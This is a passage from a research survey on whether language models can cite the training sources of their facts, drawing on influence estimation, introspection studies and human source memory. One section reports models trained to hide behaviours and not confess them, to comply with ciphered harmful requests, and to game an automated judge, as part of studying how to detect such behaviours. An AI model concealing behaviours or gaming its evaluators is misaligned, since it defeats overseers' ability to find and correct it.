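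### Retraining without the text that states a fact

Retraining can show more directly whether a model can learn a fact without the documents that state it. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, identified facts that early checkpoints of the open models OLMo 2 1B and 7B had just learned. They went back to the previous checkpoint, replaced selected documents in the next stretch of training data, and trained on that stretch again.

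When researchers replaced every document that mentioned both of a fact's entities, such as Paris and France, the model learned fewer of the facts, but its accuracy stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above that of always guessing the most common answer. When they replaced every document that mentioned either entity, the model did no better than that guess. This second change affected far more documents, 17% to 44% of the total, yet accuracy on other facts hardly moved.

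One explanation is that documents only about Paris help a model learn that Paris is the capital of France. Another is that the model had already read documents stating the fact before the checkpoint and needed only a little more exposure to the names. Nadkarni and colleagues changed only one stretch of the data, so they could not rule out the second explanation.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, avoided the problem by training small GPT-2-type models from scratch. They trained the first on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. For each fact it had learned, they removed every sentence that mentioned both of the fact's entities, and sentences that mentioned only one if that entity was fairly rare. Then they trained a second model on the remaining text. On 3,221 facts with at least ten such sentences in the full data, accuracy fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The second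 model failed on 261 of the roughly 660 facts the first had known, but it still answered the other 400 or so without the sentences most likely to have taught them.

The second model may have guessed some of these answers, since the questions were multiple choice. Sindlinger and colleagues may also have missed sentences that used unusual names for the entities when removing text, and they trained each model only once. Even so, it would be hard to say with confidence that the sentences stating a correct answer caused the first model to give it.

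Sindlinger and colleagues then used the facts the second model had lost to test influence estimates, including TrackStar and K-FAC, a version of EK-FAC without its final correction. Of K-FAC's top ten sentences for the Wikipedia model, 19% mentioned both of the fact's entities and 66% mentioned only one. TrackStar was the best method on facts, but even when they used a wrong answer for contrast, at most 26% of the top ten Wikipedia sentences mentioned both entities.

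These results agree with those of Chang and colleagues, but part of the mismatch may come from errors in the estimates. The second model lost these facts when the sentences were removed, so the sentences did matter as a group. About 22% of K-FAC's top sentences were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to the scaling step, which gives a single name a lot of weight in a very short text. TrackStar uses the same step, which could also explain some of its passages about common entities.

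Ruis and colleagues (2024) report a similar finding in larger models. They used EK-FAC on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters and found documents that support a fact among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases.

The unit that researchers remove also matters. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) continued training a 572-million-parameter English model on Persian text, then asked it in Persian about 500 facts, with five possible answers for each.

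| Persian training text | Correct answers in Persian | Correct among facts the model got wrong in English |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 46.6% | 32.1% |
| Without sentences that mention both subject and answer | 40.0% | 30.1% |
| Without any sentence that mentions the subject | 32.4% | 24.4% |
| Without a similar amount of random text | 47.2% | 30.1% |

The last column matters because the model could have carried some facts over from English. Among facts it did not know in English, removing the sentences with both names made little difference, while removing every mention of the subject lowered its performance to that of the original English model. Oji and colleagues suspect that it learned many of the facts from neighbouring sentences. One sentence might name a scientist, for example, and the next might say where "she" died. The document would then both state the fact and teach it, even though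 no single sentence contains both names. This makes the gap between stating a fact and teaching it look smaller for citations, which normally name whole documents.

Supporting documents can have a large effect as a group. Nadkarni and colleagues also used BM25 to find, for each of a set of exam questions, the 1,000 documents that best matched the question and its answer. After they replaced those documents, the 7B model's accuracy on questions it had just learned fell from 84.8% to 46.8% on one test and from 80.6% to 50.6% on another. So the tail-patch results don't show that documents found by ordinary search have little influence. But a citation usually names one document, and replacing 1,000 per question reveals little about the influence of any one of them.

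### Matching words and matching facts

Two other tools return documents quickly or accurately, but neither measures influence. Liu and colleagues built OLMoTrace to show users where a model may have learned certain word sequences. It searches the training data for exact wording. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) describes the method for a tool modelled on OLMoTrace. Starting at each token in the answer, the tool finds the longest run of tokens that occurs anywhere in the training data. It discards runs that lie inside longer ones, favours those made up of rare tokens, and retrieves documents that contain them. OLMoTrace then merges overlapping runs, so a highlighted passage may not appear in full in any document.

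The whole search takes around 4.5 seconds for an answer of about 450 tokens. It establishes only that a training document contains the same words. If a model says that Lake Varrow is "214 metres deep", the matching text could come from a page about a different lake.

Exact matching can also miss the true source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test on code with renamed variables. Every new name breaks a long match into short pieces that many documents share. OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points lower than another method at ranking the true source of passages longer than 15 tokens.

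DataDignity tests for support more strictly, since its anti-documents match an invented article's topic but not its facts. When Li and colleagues asked questions plainly, their trained program put a supporting document in its top ten 77.2% of the time, compared with 55.7% for the best search method. When they disguised the questions by asking them indirectly, the figures fell to 17.7% and 12.0%.

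They also tried a method that runs the finished language model on each candidate document and checks whether the model's resulting internal state points towards the words of the answer. This measures how the model processes the document now, not whether the model learned the answer from it. One could even run the method on a document that the model had never seen in training.

The models in DataDignity were trained on the anti-documents, which name the subject without stating the fact, along with everything else. The scoring always counts an anti-document as wrong. This is right for a test of support but might not be for a test of influence, because Chang and colleagues often found such passages to be influential. No one retrained the models without the anti-documents to find out. Li and colleagues describe a high rank as evidence of support and "not a definitive causal claim about model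 training or generation".

### Support as a score for self-citations

The same limit applies when researchers such as Huang and colleagues count a self-citation as correct because the document entails the claim. A citation can pass this test even if the model would have given the same answer without training on that document. A passing citation therefore helps a reader check the claim, but it doesn't show that the document influenced the answer.

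On C4, BM25 put a supporting passage in its top ten for 84.5% of the facts, using no information about the model or how it was trained. A model that named supporting documents equally often could be doing much the same thing from memory, by matching the subject of a claim to a fitting title.

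## Can a model tell what its answer depended on?

To name the causal origin of a fact, and not just a title that suits the subject, a model would need some trace of the document that taught it the fact. Ordinary training keeps no record of this. Leaving aside how developers scale the updates, the final weights are

$$\theta_T = \theta_0 - \eta\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t,$$

where $\theta_0$ stands for the starting weights, $g_t$ for the gradient on batch $t$ of the training documents, and $\eta$ for the step size. The model ends up with the total, not the separate terms, and many different collections of text could have produced nearly the same total. Next-token prediction doesn't reward the model for keeping track either. Training on the *Halden Gazetteer* makes "214 metres" more likely after "Lake Varrow is". The model gains nothing by also storing where that update came from, unless the gazetteer's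 name appears in text that it has to predict.

A model may still retain traces of where it learned a fact. If a source's name appeared beside the fact, the model can learn the two together, as the pairing hypothesis holds. The model may also repeat a source's characteristic phrasing, which could hint at a type of document, though rarely at a single one. The order in which the model learned things could also leave a trace, even if no text mentioned that order.

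### Traces of learning order

Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, tested whether a model retains information about when it learned something. They took facts about 16,000 famous people, replaced each name with a meaningless alias such as "sjdhf", and split the people into six groups. They fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on one group after another, then trained a probe, a simple classifier, on the model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text). The probe could tell aliases in the first group from those in the last more than 90% of the time, even for aliases it had not been trained on.

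The model could also learn to report this information. The researchers took a model that had learned two groups in turn and fine-tuned it to answer "Which training stage is this alias from?" It answered correctly for 79.8% of the aliases left out of the fine-tuning.

This comes close to a test of access, in which only the origin of a fact changes. The aliases are meaningless, the groups are alike, and none of the original training text mentions a stage. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues mixed the groups from the start, the probe did no better than chance. So the model retained something about the origin of its knowledge that it could not have learned from a label in the text.

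But the trace mostly shows how recently the model encountered a name. When the researchers trained the model on an earlier group again, that group's aliases moved to the "most recent" end of the scale, and training on a group for longer pushed its aliases the same way. In another version, every person appeared in two training stages, but with different questions in each. The model might learn someone's birth date in the first stage and occupation in the second. The probe identified the stage of a particular question only about 60% of the time, and the signal vanished after further training on mixed data. This result is the most relevant to citation because a citation is supposed to give the source of a particular fact.

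Even the 79.8% result provides only about 0.27 bits of information per alias, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. A citation that picks out one of the 3.1 billion documents used to pretrain OLMo-2-32B requires about 31.5 bits.

### When the possible cause is in the prompt

Causes in the prompt are much easier to study because an experimenter can delete them and ask the question again. *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to check whether models can report what influenced their answers.

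Suppose a user asks how deep Lake Varrow is and adds, "I think it's 214 metres." The model answers 214 metres. Zhou and colleagues would then ask the question four more times without the suggestion. They count the suggestion as influential if at most one of the four answers is 214 metres, and as non-influential if at least three are, because the model would probably have given that answer anyway. They leave out cases with exactly two. They also count a suggestion as non-influential if the model's original answer doesn't match it.

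They instructed each model to end its answer with a line naming any supplied information that the answer depended on, or "none" if it had answered from its own knowledge. They scored these lines by balanced accuracy:

$$\text{BA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[P(\text{credits it} \mid \text{influential}) + P(\text{does not credit it} \mid \text{non-influential})\big].$$

A model that always or never credits the suggestion scores 0.50. The table shows results for some of the models on 1,708 questions about trivia and common misconceptions.

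| Model | Credits influential suggestions | Credits non-influential suggestions | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 31% | 7% | 0.62 |
| GPT-5 | 16% | 3% | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | 0.50 |

All eleven frontier models in the study scored between 0.50 and 0.66. Nine of them disclosed only 1% to 31% of the suggestions that influenced their answers. The other two, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5 mini, disclosed more but also credited many suggestions that had made no difference. Suggestions rarely influenced these models, so each score is based on only 126 to 396 cases in which one did. Still, the models had the suggestion in their prompts when they wrote the line, a great advantage over having to name a document from training.

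### Training on the results of removal

Zhou and colleagues then used a method they call CREDIT to train smaller models to do better. They kept each model's own reasoning and answer and rewrote only the last line to match the result of the removal test. On a test set of 105 questions, this raised the balanced accuracy of Qwen3-8B from 0.49 to 0.86. Training on the same lines in shuffled order left it at 0.50, so the improvement came from matching the lines to the test results, not from practice with the format.

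The 0.86 overstates how much the model learned about influence. A rule that attributes the answer to the suggestion whenever the two match would score between 0.76 and 0.89, depending on the model and question set, because a model rarely gives a suggested wrong answer unless the suggestion influenced it. But the rule can't distinguish a suggestion that changed the answer from one that matched what the model would have said anyway. Among answers that matched the suggestion, Qwen3-8B still improved substantially, from 0.49 to 0.77, and this result is more informative than the 0.86.

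The model might achieve this by estimating how likely it was to know the answer already. If a question is obscure and the answer matches the suggestion, the answer probably depended on the suggestion. A model could make that estimate from the question alone, without any information about how it arrived at its answer. CREDIT did beat asking the untrained model whether it knew the answer, but training could have improved the same kind of estimate. Zhou and colleagues don't claim that the model introspects, and they note that evidence of introspection would require cases in which the supplied information doesn't reveal whether the answer depended on it.

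The models also learned mainly to report the kinds of source covered in training. After training on user suggestions alone, Qwen3-8B got worse at reporting the influence of search results and other tool outputs, and its score fell from 0.72 to 0.53. Training on four kinds of source raised that score to 0.84 and helped with some kinds it had not been trained on, but the score for notes in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) rose only from 0.62 to 0.63.

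Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, provide better evidence that such training can connect a report to the computation behind an answer. They trained Qwen3-8B to say how its answer would change if they removed a cue, such as a hint in a multiple-choice question. The labels described the model's behaviour before training. A penalty limited how much that behaviour changed during training, but it still changed a little, so some labels no longer matched it. In those cases, on the questions with hints, the model's explanations matched its new behaviour 79% of the time, even though it had trained only on labels for its old behaviour.

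They then copied activations from one run of the model into another. Changes that shifted the answer also tended to shift the explanation, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 for a model trained without the penalty. The explanation therefore seems to reuse much of the computation that produces the answer. A model that had only memorised which hints usually matter would be unlikely to show this result.

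### Citations attached after the answer

The same problem arises with citations of retrieved pages. Some systems write an answer and then search for pages that support it. Wallat and colleagues call the resulting citations unfaithful by design, because the model can't have used a page found afterwards. Citations could be faithful if the model has the pages in its prompt and cites them as it writes, but Wallat and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees this.

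In their test with planted phrases, Command R+ cited the altered passage 57% of the time when the passage was relevant to the question but the model had not cited it before. The rate was 55% when the model had already cited the passage for something else, but only 12% when the passage was random. So the planted words had much more effect in a passage on a suitable topic. This resembles the title lures that Huang and colleagues found in self-citations.

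Wallat and colleagues argue that when a model answers from parametric knowledge, it should cite itself or give no citation. CREDIT follows much the same rule, since its correct label in that case is "none". That label distinguishes parametric knowledge from the prompt but treats everything the model learned in training as one source. A self-citation has to identify the training document responsible for the answer.

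### Reports of learned behaviour

There is better evidence that models can report some effects of training on themselves. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder and colleagues count a report as introspection only if the model could not have derived the fact from its training data, which they test by giving the same data to a second model. A model trained to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations predicted that behaviour better than the second model did, although models struggled with long outputs such as stories. In *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues found that models without special training generally predicted themselves better than other models did, on tasks such as predicting a particular word of their own reply (p = 0.021).

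By this standard, even a perfect score on BioCite would not show introspection, because a second model trained on the same documents could learn the same pairings of facts and identifiers and give the same citations.

Betley and colleagues went further in *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), arguing that models are aware of the behaviours they have learned. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) studied a case of this in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*. They trained models to make choices for 100 fictional characters whose preferences were generated at random, so guessing would not help. One character, Gregor Samsa, chose between washing machines according to fixed weights on features such as noise and price. The training data contained only the choices, not the weights. The researchers then asked the model, in a separate conversation, how much weight Samsa gave to each feature.

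A model can learn something well enough to act on it and still be unable to describe it. After 1,000 training steps, the preferences revealed by a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended ones, but its reported preferences had a correlation of only 0.25 with those its choices revealed. After 3,000 steps, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. Smaller Qwen models trained in the same way made good choices but never learned to report their preferences accurately.

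Atkinson and colleagues also looked for a sign of accurate reporting inside the models. For each of 32 characters, they trained one small set of additional weights on top of the accurate reporter and another on top of the inaccurate one. They then measured how much each part of the added weights contributed to the choices and to the reports. The two patterns of contribution had an average similarity of 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones, where 1 would mean identical patterns. This suggests that accurate reports draw on some of the same learned information as the choices, which fits with what Guo and colleagues found. A similar measurement might one day help distinguish citations that depend on origin from those that don't, but someone would first need a model whose citations do depend on origin.

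In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models to report their own behaviours. They made hundreds of versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, each with a known behaviour, such as adding errors when asked to fix spelling. They then trained a single adapter, a small set of extra weights, that made each version describe its behaviour. They tested the adapter on 56 new models that other researchers had given hidden behaviours and trained not to confess them. An automated investigator using the adapter identified the hidden behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool.

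In two experiments, models with the adapter described some of what they had learned to do but left out an important part of how or why they had learned it. In the first, Shenoy and colleagues fine-tuned nine models to answer harmful requests written in cipher. With the adapter, these models often said that they complied with harmful requests, but they never mentioned the cipher. The researchers explain that the names of the ciphers appeared only in the users' messages, which the models did not learn to produce. In the second, a model had learned dozens of habits that exploit flaws in an automated judge. With the adapter, it reported 16 of 52 habits but never said that it was trying to get a high score from the judge.

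### Simpler explanations for accurate reports

A model's report about itself may be correct without depending on any information about its own states. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) reexamined two kinds of experiment that had seemed to show introspection, one of which concerned whether a model relies on its memory or its prompt. In that experiment, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues gave models false evidence, for instance that Rome is the capital of France. They computed from the activations how strongly each competing answer dominated, sorted the results into three levels, and asked the model to predict the level from examples. Llama 3 70B predicted the level correctly 46% of the time for the remembered answer and 54% of the time for the false one.

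Singh and colleagues trained classifiers only on the model's initial representations of two names, such as "France" and "Rome". The classifiers were right 50% and 55% of the time. The names alone carry enough information to match the model's performance, perhaps because the model tends to rely on memory for familiar places. This doesn't prove that the model used such clues, but its success is no longer evidence that it did anything more.

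In the other kind of experiment, researchers alter a model's activations and test whether it detects the change. Singh and colleagues added a condition in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often reported tampering in this condition too, so their reports may show only that something was unusual.

Singh and colleagues also argue that introspection in the strong sense requires a model to represent its internal states as its own, as well as have access to them, much as a program can examine a description of its own data. Someone who wants to know where a claim came from doesn't need the model to do this. A citation that reliably changed when the claim's origin changed would be informative even if the model represented nothing about itself.

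A model can also contain information that doesn't appear in its reports. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered a model's activations at one of nine sentences and asked the model which sentence it was. Early in pretraining, a probe found the right sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance, 11.1%. By the end of base training, the model's answers were correct 89.6% of the time. So even if a future probe recovered the origin of a fact from a model's activations, the model's citations might not use that information.

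A model can also learn a self-report directly from its training examples. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, traced the stock phrases that chatbots use to deny being conscious. These phrases were almost absent from the pretraining text of the small models she studied but common in the example dialogues used for later training. She argues that a self-report is evidence for what it claims only if it refers to the model and is partly caused by the state it reports. A model could likewise learn to say "I learned this from the *Varrow Basin Survey*" because its training examples contained sentences of that form. People also give sincere but mistaken accounts of why they did things, so a confident tone is weak evidence from either a person or a model.

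### From prompts to training documents

The positive results do not transfer easily to self-citation, partly because reporting a learned disposition is different from identifying the documents that instilled it. The model that makes choices for Gregor Samsa can report how much he cares about noise. It learned this from many example choices, and removing any one of them would probably have changed very little. Its report summarises their combined effect, so it could be accurate without identifying any of them.

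Removing a document from training also changes the model's weights, whereas removing a hint changes only the prompt. To predict its answer without a hint, a model can in principle use its existing weights to simulate its response to the shorter prompt. Singh and colleagues note that this sort of simulation could explain self-prediction of the kind Binder and colleagues found. To predict its answer had the gazetteer been left out of training, the model would have to work out what its weights would have been, or have some stored trace of the gazetteer's effect. The experiments on learning order found only a faint trace of this kind for individual training examples, and it disappeared with more training.

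The compute needed to obtain correct labels is a further obstacle. CREDIT uses four short extra answers to test whether a suggestion influenced a model, so Zhou and colleagues could label thousands of examples. An equally direct label would require at least one more pretraining run for each pretraining document.

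## What do human errors about the source of a memory show?

People often know a fact without remembering where they learned it, and sometimes they confidently name the wrong source. Psychologists distinguish item memory (remembering something at all) from source memory (remembering where, when and how one came across it). *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) uses this distinction to study what people misremember about work they did with an AI system. People are a useful comparison for self-citation because an experimenter can control what they read or hear and later ask them where they got it.

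### Inferring the source of a memory

*Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) describes the leading theory of how people identify the source of a memory. According to this theory, people mostly infer the source instead of retrieving a label for it. They base the inference on qualities such as how much sensory detail the memory has, what time and place go with it, and how much thinking they remember doing. They usually make these judgements quickly, but they can also reason about what is plausible. For example, someone who remembers a conversation with a person they have never met might conclude that they only imagined it.

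These judgements go wrong when the memory is incomplete or ambiguous. An encyclopedia entry, also titled *Source Monitoring*, gives the example of a witness who must decide whether they saw a defendant holding a knife or only heard about the knife later.

Suppose the witness has a vivid mental picture of the knife. To put invented numbers on the case, say that 80% of the things people saw leave a picture this vivid, compared with 20% of the things they only heard about. If seeing and hearing were equally likely to begin with, the probability that the witness saw the knife is

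$$\frac{0.8}{0.8+0.2} = 80\%.$$

Now suppose interviewers have repeatedly asked the witness to imagine the scene, so that 60% of the things the witness only heard about also come with a vivid picture. The probability falls to 0.8/1.4, or 57%, even though the picture looks the same to the witness. A quality of a memory helps identify its source only if that quality is more common with one source than with another.

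The same difficulty arises when a model chooses a title because it suits the topic. The *Varrow Basin Survey* and the *Halden Gazetteer* both suit a claim about the depth of Lake Varrow, so the topic does little to show which one the model learned the figure from. The title lures in Huang and colleagues' experiments were errors of this kind.

### Cryptomnesia and false fame

In cryptomnesia, or inadvertent plagiarism, a person presents someone else's idea as their own without remembering having encountered it before. Alan Brown and Dana Murphy tested for it in 1989. People in a group took turns naming items in a category. Later, each person tried to recall their own answers, then to think of new ones that nobody in the group had given. In both tasks, people gave others' answers more often than chance would explain. Plagiarism Today's *Is Cryptomnesia Real?* (2018) puts the rate at 3 to 9%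 of cases.

The rate of plagiarism depends on the task. In *Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993), people took turns with a "computer partner" to find words in puzzles, then tried to recall their own words and find new ones. They plagiarised substantially more than Brown and Murphy's participants had. The rate also varied with the delay before the test and how thoroughly people had processed the words.

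People also misattribute their own ideas to others. When later experimenters asked participants to recall a partner's answers, the participants often included their own, and these errors made up a larger share of what they recalled than plagiarism usually does. A wish to take credit can't explain these errors. They are easier to explain if people remember the answers but forget who gave them. *Claiming hidden memories as one's own ideas* (2013), a review of two decades of this research, concludes that source monitoring is the most plausible explanation of inadvertent plagiarism.

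*Becoming Famous Overnight* (Jacoby, Brown and colleagues, 1989) showed that reading something can influence a judgement after the memory of reading it has faded. Participants read a list of names of people who were not famous. They mistakenly judged some of these names to be famous when tested a day later, but not when tested immediately. The names probably still felt familiar after a day, but participants no longer remembered that the familiarity came from the list. A person who remembers the list can discount the feeling. In related experiments, dividing people's attention made them much worse at recognising the names they had read but did not weaken the effect on their judgements.

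False fame is probably the closest human parallel to a model that has learned a fact but not its source. In both cases, earlier text changes a later answer even when the person or model cannot identify that text.

### "My Sweet Lord"

A well-known court case involved a similar failure of source memory. In *Bright Tunes Music Corp. v. Harrisongs Music, Ltd* (1976), the American judge Richard Owen found that George Harrison's "My Sweet Lord" infringed the copyright in "He's So Fine", a 1963 hit by the Chiffons. In a later opinion in the same dispute, *ABKCO Music, Inc. v. Harrisongs Music*, Owen restated his finding that Harrison had "subconsciously plagiarized" the older song. Musicologize's *Bright Tunes Music Corp. v. Harrisongs Music, Ltd* explains that Harrison was liable even though he had not copied the song consciously.

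According to EBSCO's *Former Beatle George Harrison Loses Plagiarism Lawsuit*, the melody took shape gradually, as the musician Billy Preston picked up a phrase and the tune was revised several times. If so, Harrison had real memories of working on it. On Johnson and colleagues' account, such memories give people a reason to judge an idea their own, so Harrison could have sincerely but mistakenly believed the melody was his.

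The case is weaker evidence than the experiments. Owen relied on the songs' similarity and Harrison's access to the earlier one. Nobody could run the equivalent of a retraining counterfactual and test whether Harrison would have written the same melody without hearing "He's So Fine". Plagiarism Today notes that most anecdotes about cryptomnesia have other possible explanations. Here, Harrison might have arrived at some of the same short phrases independently.

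### Confident explanations of one's own behaviour

A self-citation can also resemble a person's explanation of why they did something. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed evidence that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. People sometimes fail to notice an influence or their response to it. They may also notice both without realising that one affected the other.

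Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their behaviour by judging which causes would plausibly produce it. A shopper who chose a shirt mainly because it lay nearest might say they chose it for its quality, since quality is a normal reason to buy a shirt. If quality had been the reason, the same method would have given the right answer. So a correct explanation does not show that the shopper observed the cause. Likewise, a correct self-citation does not show that a language model observed where its knowledge came from.

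If people work this way, an outsider with the same general beliefs could often explain their behaviour as well as they can. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports a similar result for language models, whose self-descriptions fitted other models about as well as they fitted the models that gave them.

Critics soon objected that Nisbett and Wilson had not defined which mental processes people can't report on, and that several of the studies behind their view used inappropriate statistical tests. The critics reanalysed one of these studies and found clear evidence that participants had access to the causes of their judgements. They recommended asking under what conditions people have such access, rather than whether they have it. Hurlburt (1990), in *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend*, used Nisbett and Wilson's related dispute with the psychologists Ericsson and Simon as an example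 of how polarised views on introspection had become.

Later work partly supported both sides. When researchers asked people to describe their thinking after finishing a task, they found substantial forgetting or fabrication in every task they tried. But they concluded that such reports need to be checked case by case, not that they are always worthless.

### Source-monitoring tests on language models

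In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) adapted a test designed for people to six open models from the Gemma 3 and Llama families, each with at least 12 billion parameters. Each item was a pair of words. The experimenters either supplied both words and had the model repeat the second, or supplied only the first and had the model make up the second. They then asked the model whether the second word was external (supplied) or internal (the model's own).

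When asked during the same short exchange, every model correctly identified all of its own words. Accuracy on supplied words ranged from about 48% for the smallest model in one version of the test to 100% for others. Many of the errors began when the model wrote a different word instead of repeating the supplied one, so it would be partly right to call that word its own.

In the harder version, the models went through all the pairs before answering any questions about sources. The experimenters ran 4,800 conversations, each with 10 or 20 pairs. Without feedback, the models correctly identified 76% of the supplied words but only 38% of their own. Ranjan and colleagues see this as consistent with source-monitoring theory, in which details of the outside event help people recognise what they perceived.

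A simpler explanation is that the models tended to answer "external". There were only two possible answers, so a model that correctly identified 38% of its own words must have called the other 62% external, not far below the 76% for supplied words. On a standard measure of discrimination that corrects for this tendency, most models scored close to zero, so they could hardly tell the two kinds of word apart. Llama 3.3 70B was a clear exception, scoring 2.0 in the shorter conversations, which is equivalent to about 84% correct for a judge with no bias towards either answer.

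Telling the models whether they were right did not reliably help. Average accuracy was about 57% for both kinds of word. The smallest model began to give the wrong answer more often than chance, as though it had swapped the two labels. Llama 3.3 became slightly more accurate, but its confidence ratings became misleading, tending to be higher when it was wrong.

The human studies that Ranjan and colleagues cite found accuracy well above chance but far from perfect, with a similar tendency to mistake imagined words for supplied ones. The comparison is rough because the designs differ. People also had to remember where the words came from, whereas the conversation itself records who wrote each word, provided that the software kept all of it in the prompt. The models' errors were therefore failures to use a record that was probably still there.

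Xu (2026), in *Mine or Yours?*, produced a more striking confusion by linking two copies of the same model. Each copy read its own card about choosing a delivery service. The cards assigned different priorities, such as fastest delivery and highest reliability, and only one mentioned a surcharge on Thursdays. Xu then let the copy without this detail draw on its partner's cache, the internal values a model stores for text it has already processed.

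The receiver gave the right surcharge every time, so it could use the information on the partner's card. But when Xu asked which priority it had been assigned at the start, Qwen3-4B gave the partner's priority in 49.3% of answers and Llama-3.1-8B in 49.1%. Neither did so without the link. A receiver that didn't distinguish its own priority from the partner's would make this mistake about half the time. The partner's card included the partner's name, but this hardly reduced the errors.

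How the information arrived made a large difference. When the partner instead sent a signed text message explaining its choice, neither model ever claimed the partner's priority as its own. When Xu kept the link but moved the partner's cache in front of the receiver's context, this error fell to 5% in Qwen but only to 43% in Llama. Even then, the receiver could not reliably tell which priority belonged to whom. When asked for the partner's priority, Qwen answered correctly 12.8% of the time, down from 17.3% before the move.

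The models could not detect the problem by introspection either. With a stronger link, Qwen answered 96.1% of the time that another participant's memory had been inserted into its own, but it gave the same answer 93.9% of the time when the inserted memory was a copy of its own.

Xu compares the receiver's mistake to Brown and Murphy's participants claiming other people's answers as their own. The errors are similar in that the content is kept but the information about whose it was is lost. But the 49% and the 3 to 9% do not measure the same ability. Joining two caches is also an unusual intervention, and neither experiment tested whether a model could identify the training document it had learned something from.

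### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

Human errors show that people can know something after forgetting where they learned it, and can sincerely name a source that they have inferred from the content and from what seems plausible. The experiments on self-citation suggest that models can do much the same.

The comparison fails when a person can recall the occasion on which they learned something. Someone who read a lake's depth in the *Halden Gazetteer* might remember the library, the map on the facing page, or their surprise at the figure. These details come from the occasion, so they can help the person tell whether the figure came from the gazetteer or from a survey that gives the same one. Training on the gazetteer leaves a model with no such details.

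During a conversation, a model has something a little closer to an episode. Afendulev and colleagues asked four models whether an answer had come from a supplied document or from their own knowledge. Removing the document from the cache after the model had answered never changed its report. But when they copied the cached state of the question and answer from a run with a supporting document into a run with an irrelevant one, the report switched to match the run with the supporting document in every case they counted. The answer was the same in both runs, so the model was not judging the source from the answer's wording alone.

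This state may record that a suitable document was available rather than that the model used it. The results also include only runs in which the model had initially reported the expected source. Because the state belongs to a single conversation, it can't help identify the source of what the model learned in training.

People also don't remember when or where they learned much of what they know. Most adults can't recall learning that Paris is the capital of France. If asked for a source, they might guess "school", probably correctly. A self-citation is more like this guess than like a memory of reading a particular book.

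Such a guess can still be useful. Brown and Murphy's participants were wrong about the source in only 3 to 9% of cases, though they probably relied heavily on inference. But they only had to distinguish their own answers from those of a few other people. The number of possible sources also matters for models, which did far better at naming one of five datasets than one of thousands of titles.

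## Do self-citations agree with influence estimates and retraining?

Researchers could test whether self-citations reveal causal origin by comparing them with influence estimates or, better, with the results of retraining. Five searches of arXiv found no study that makes this comparison, though one may exist elsewhere. Researchers who train models to cite sources mostly check whether the cited document supports the claim or matches the one labeled as correct, and those who estimate influence generally don't ask the model for a source.

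### The closest existing tests

Mo and colleagues come closest to testing this, because they knew which dataset each training example came from and could score the model's tags against that record. But they compared the tags only with methods that work from the text of an answer, and none of those methods measures what caused the answer.

In a further test, Mo and colleagues had a language model break the profiles of fictional authors into single facts and write new questions that combined them. Both of their trained models gave the right dataset tag every time, which they take as proof that the tags don't depend on surface wording. But only one of the five datasets was about fictional authors, so a model could get a perfect score by recognising the subject. To test whether the tags track origin, one could teach the models some authors' facts through a different dataset and check whether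 the tag changed.

In work on citing retrieved pages, Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if the answer depends causally on the cited document. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) looks for this dependence with activation patching, which replaces some of the model's internal values during a run to see how the output changes. The method works because the document is in the prompt while the model answers.

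Khalifa and colleagues suggest that citations from a model's own weights are arguably more faithful than citations of retrieved pages, because the citation mechanism is part of the model. But the weights also contain associations learned separately from the fact, so the model can cite a title from its weights that had nothing to do with how it learned the fact.

### The common-cause argument

Comparing citations with retraining results on a corpus like BioCite would not be enough to decide between the two hypotheses. When a model learns a fact and an identifier from the same passage, its citations can reliably match the fact's causal origin even if it never uses information about its training history. Training on the passage makes the model more likely to answer with the fact and more likely to follow the fact with the identifier. The second effect alone is enough for the model to cite the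 passage.

If experimenters removed the passage and retrained the model, it would probably lose both the fact and the citation. We would expect this whether or not the model had access to the origin of its knowledge, so the result would show only that the citation was reliable.

The reliability depends on the training data as well as the model. Let $r$ be the share of facts for which the model recalls the paired identifier, and let $s$ be the share for which the passage that supplied the pairing also taught the fact. If these are independent, and the model names a wrong document whenever it fails to recall the pairing, then

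$$P(\text{citation names the causal origin}) = r \times s.$$

With $r = 0.9$ and $s = 0.95$, the model names the causal origin for about 86% of facts. With $s = 0.4$, it does so for 36%, although it remembers pairings just as well.

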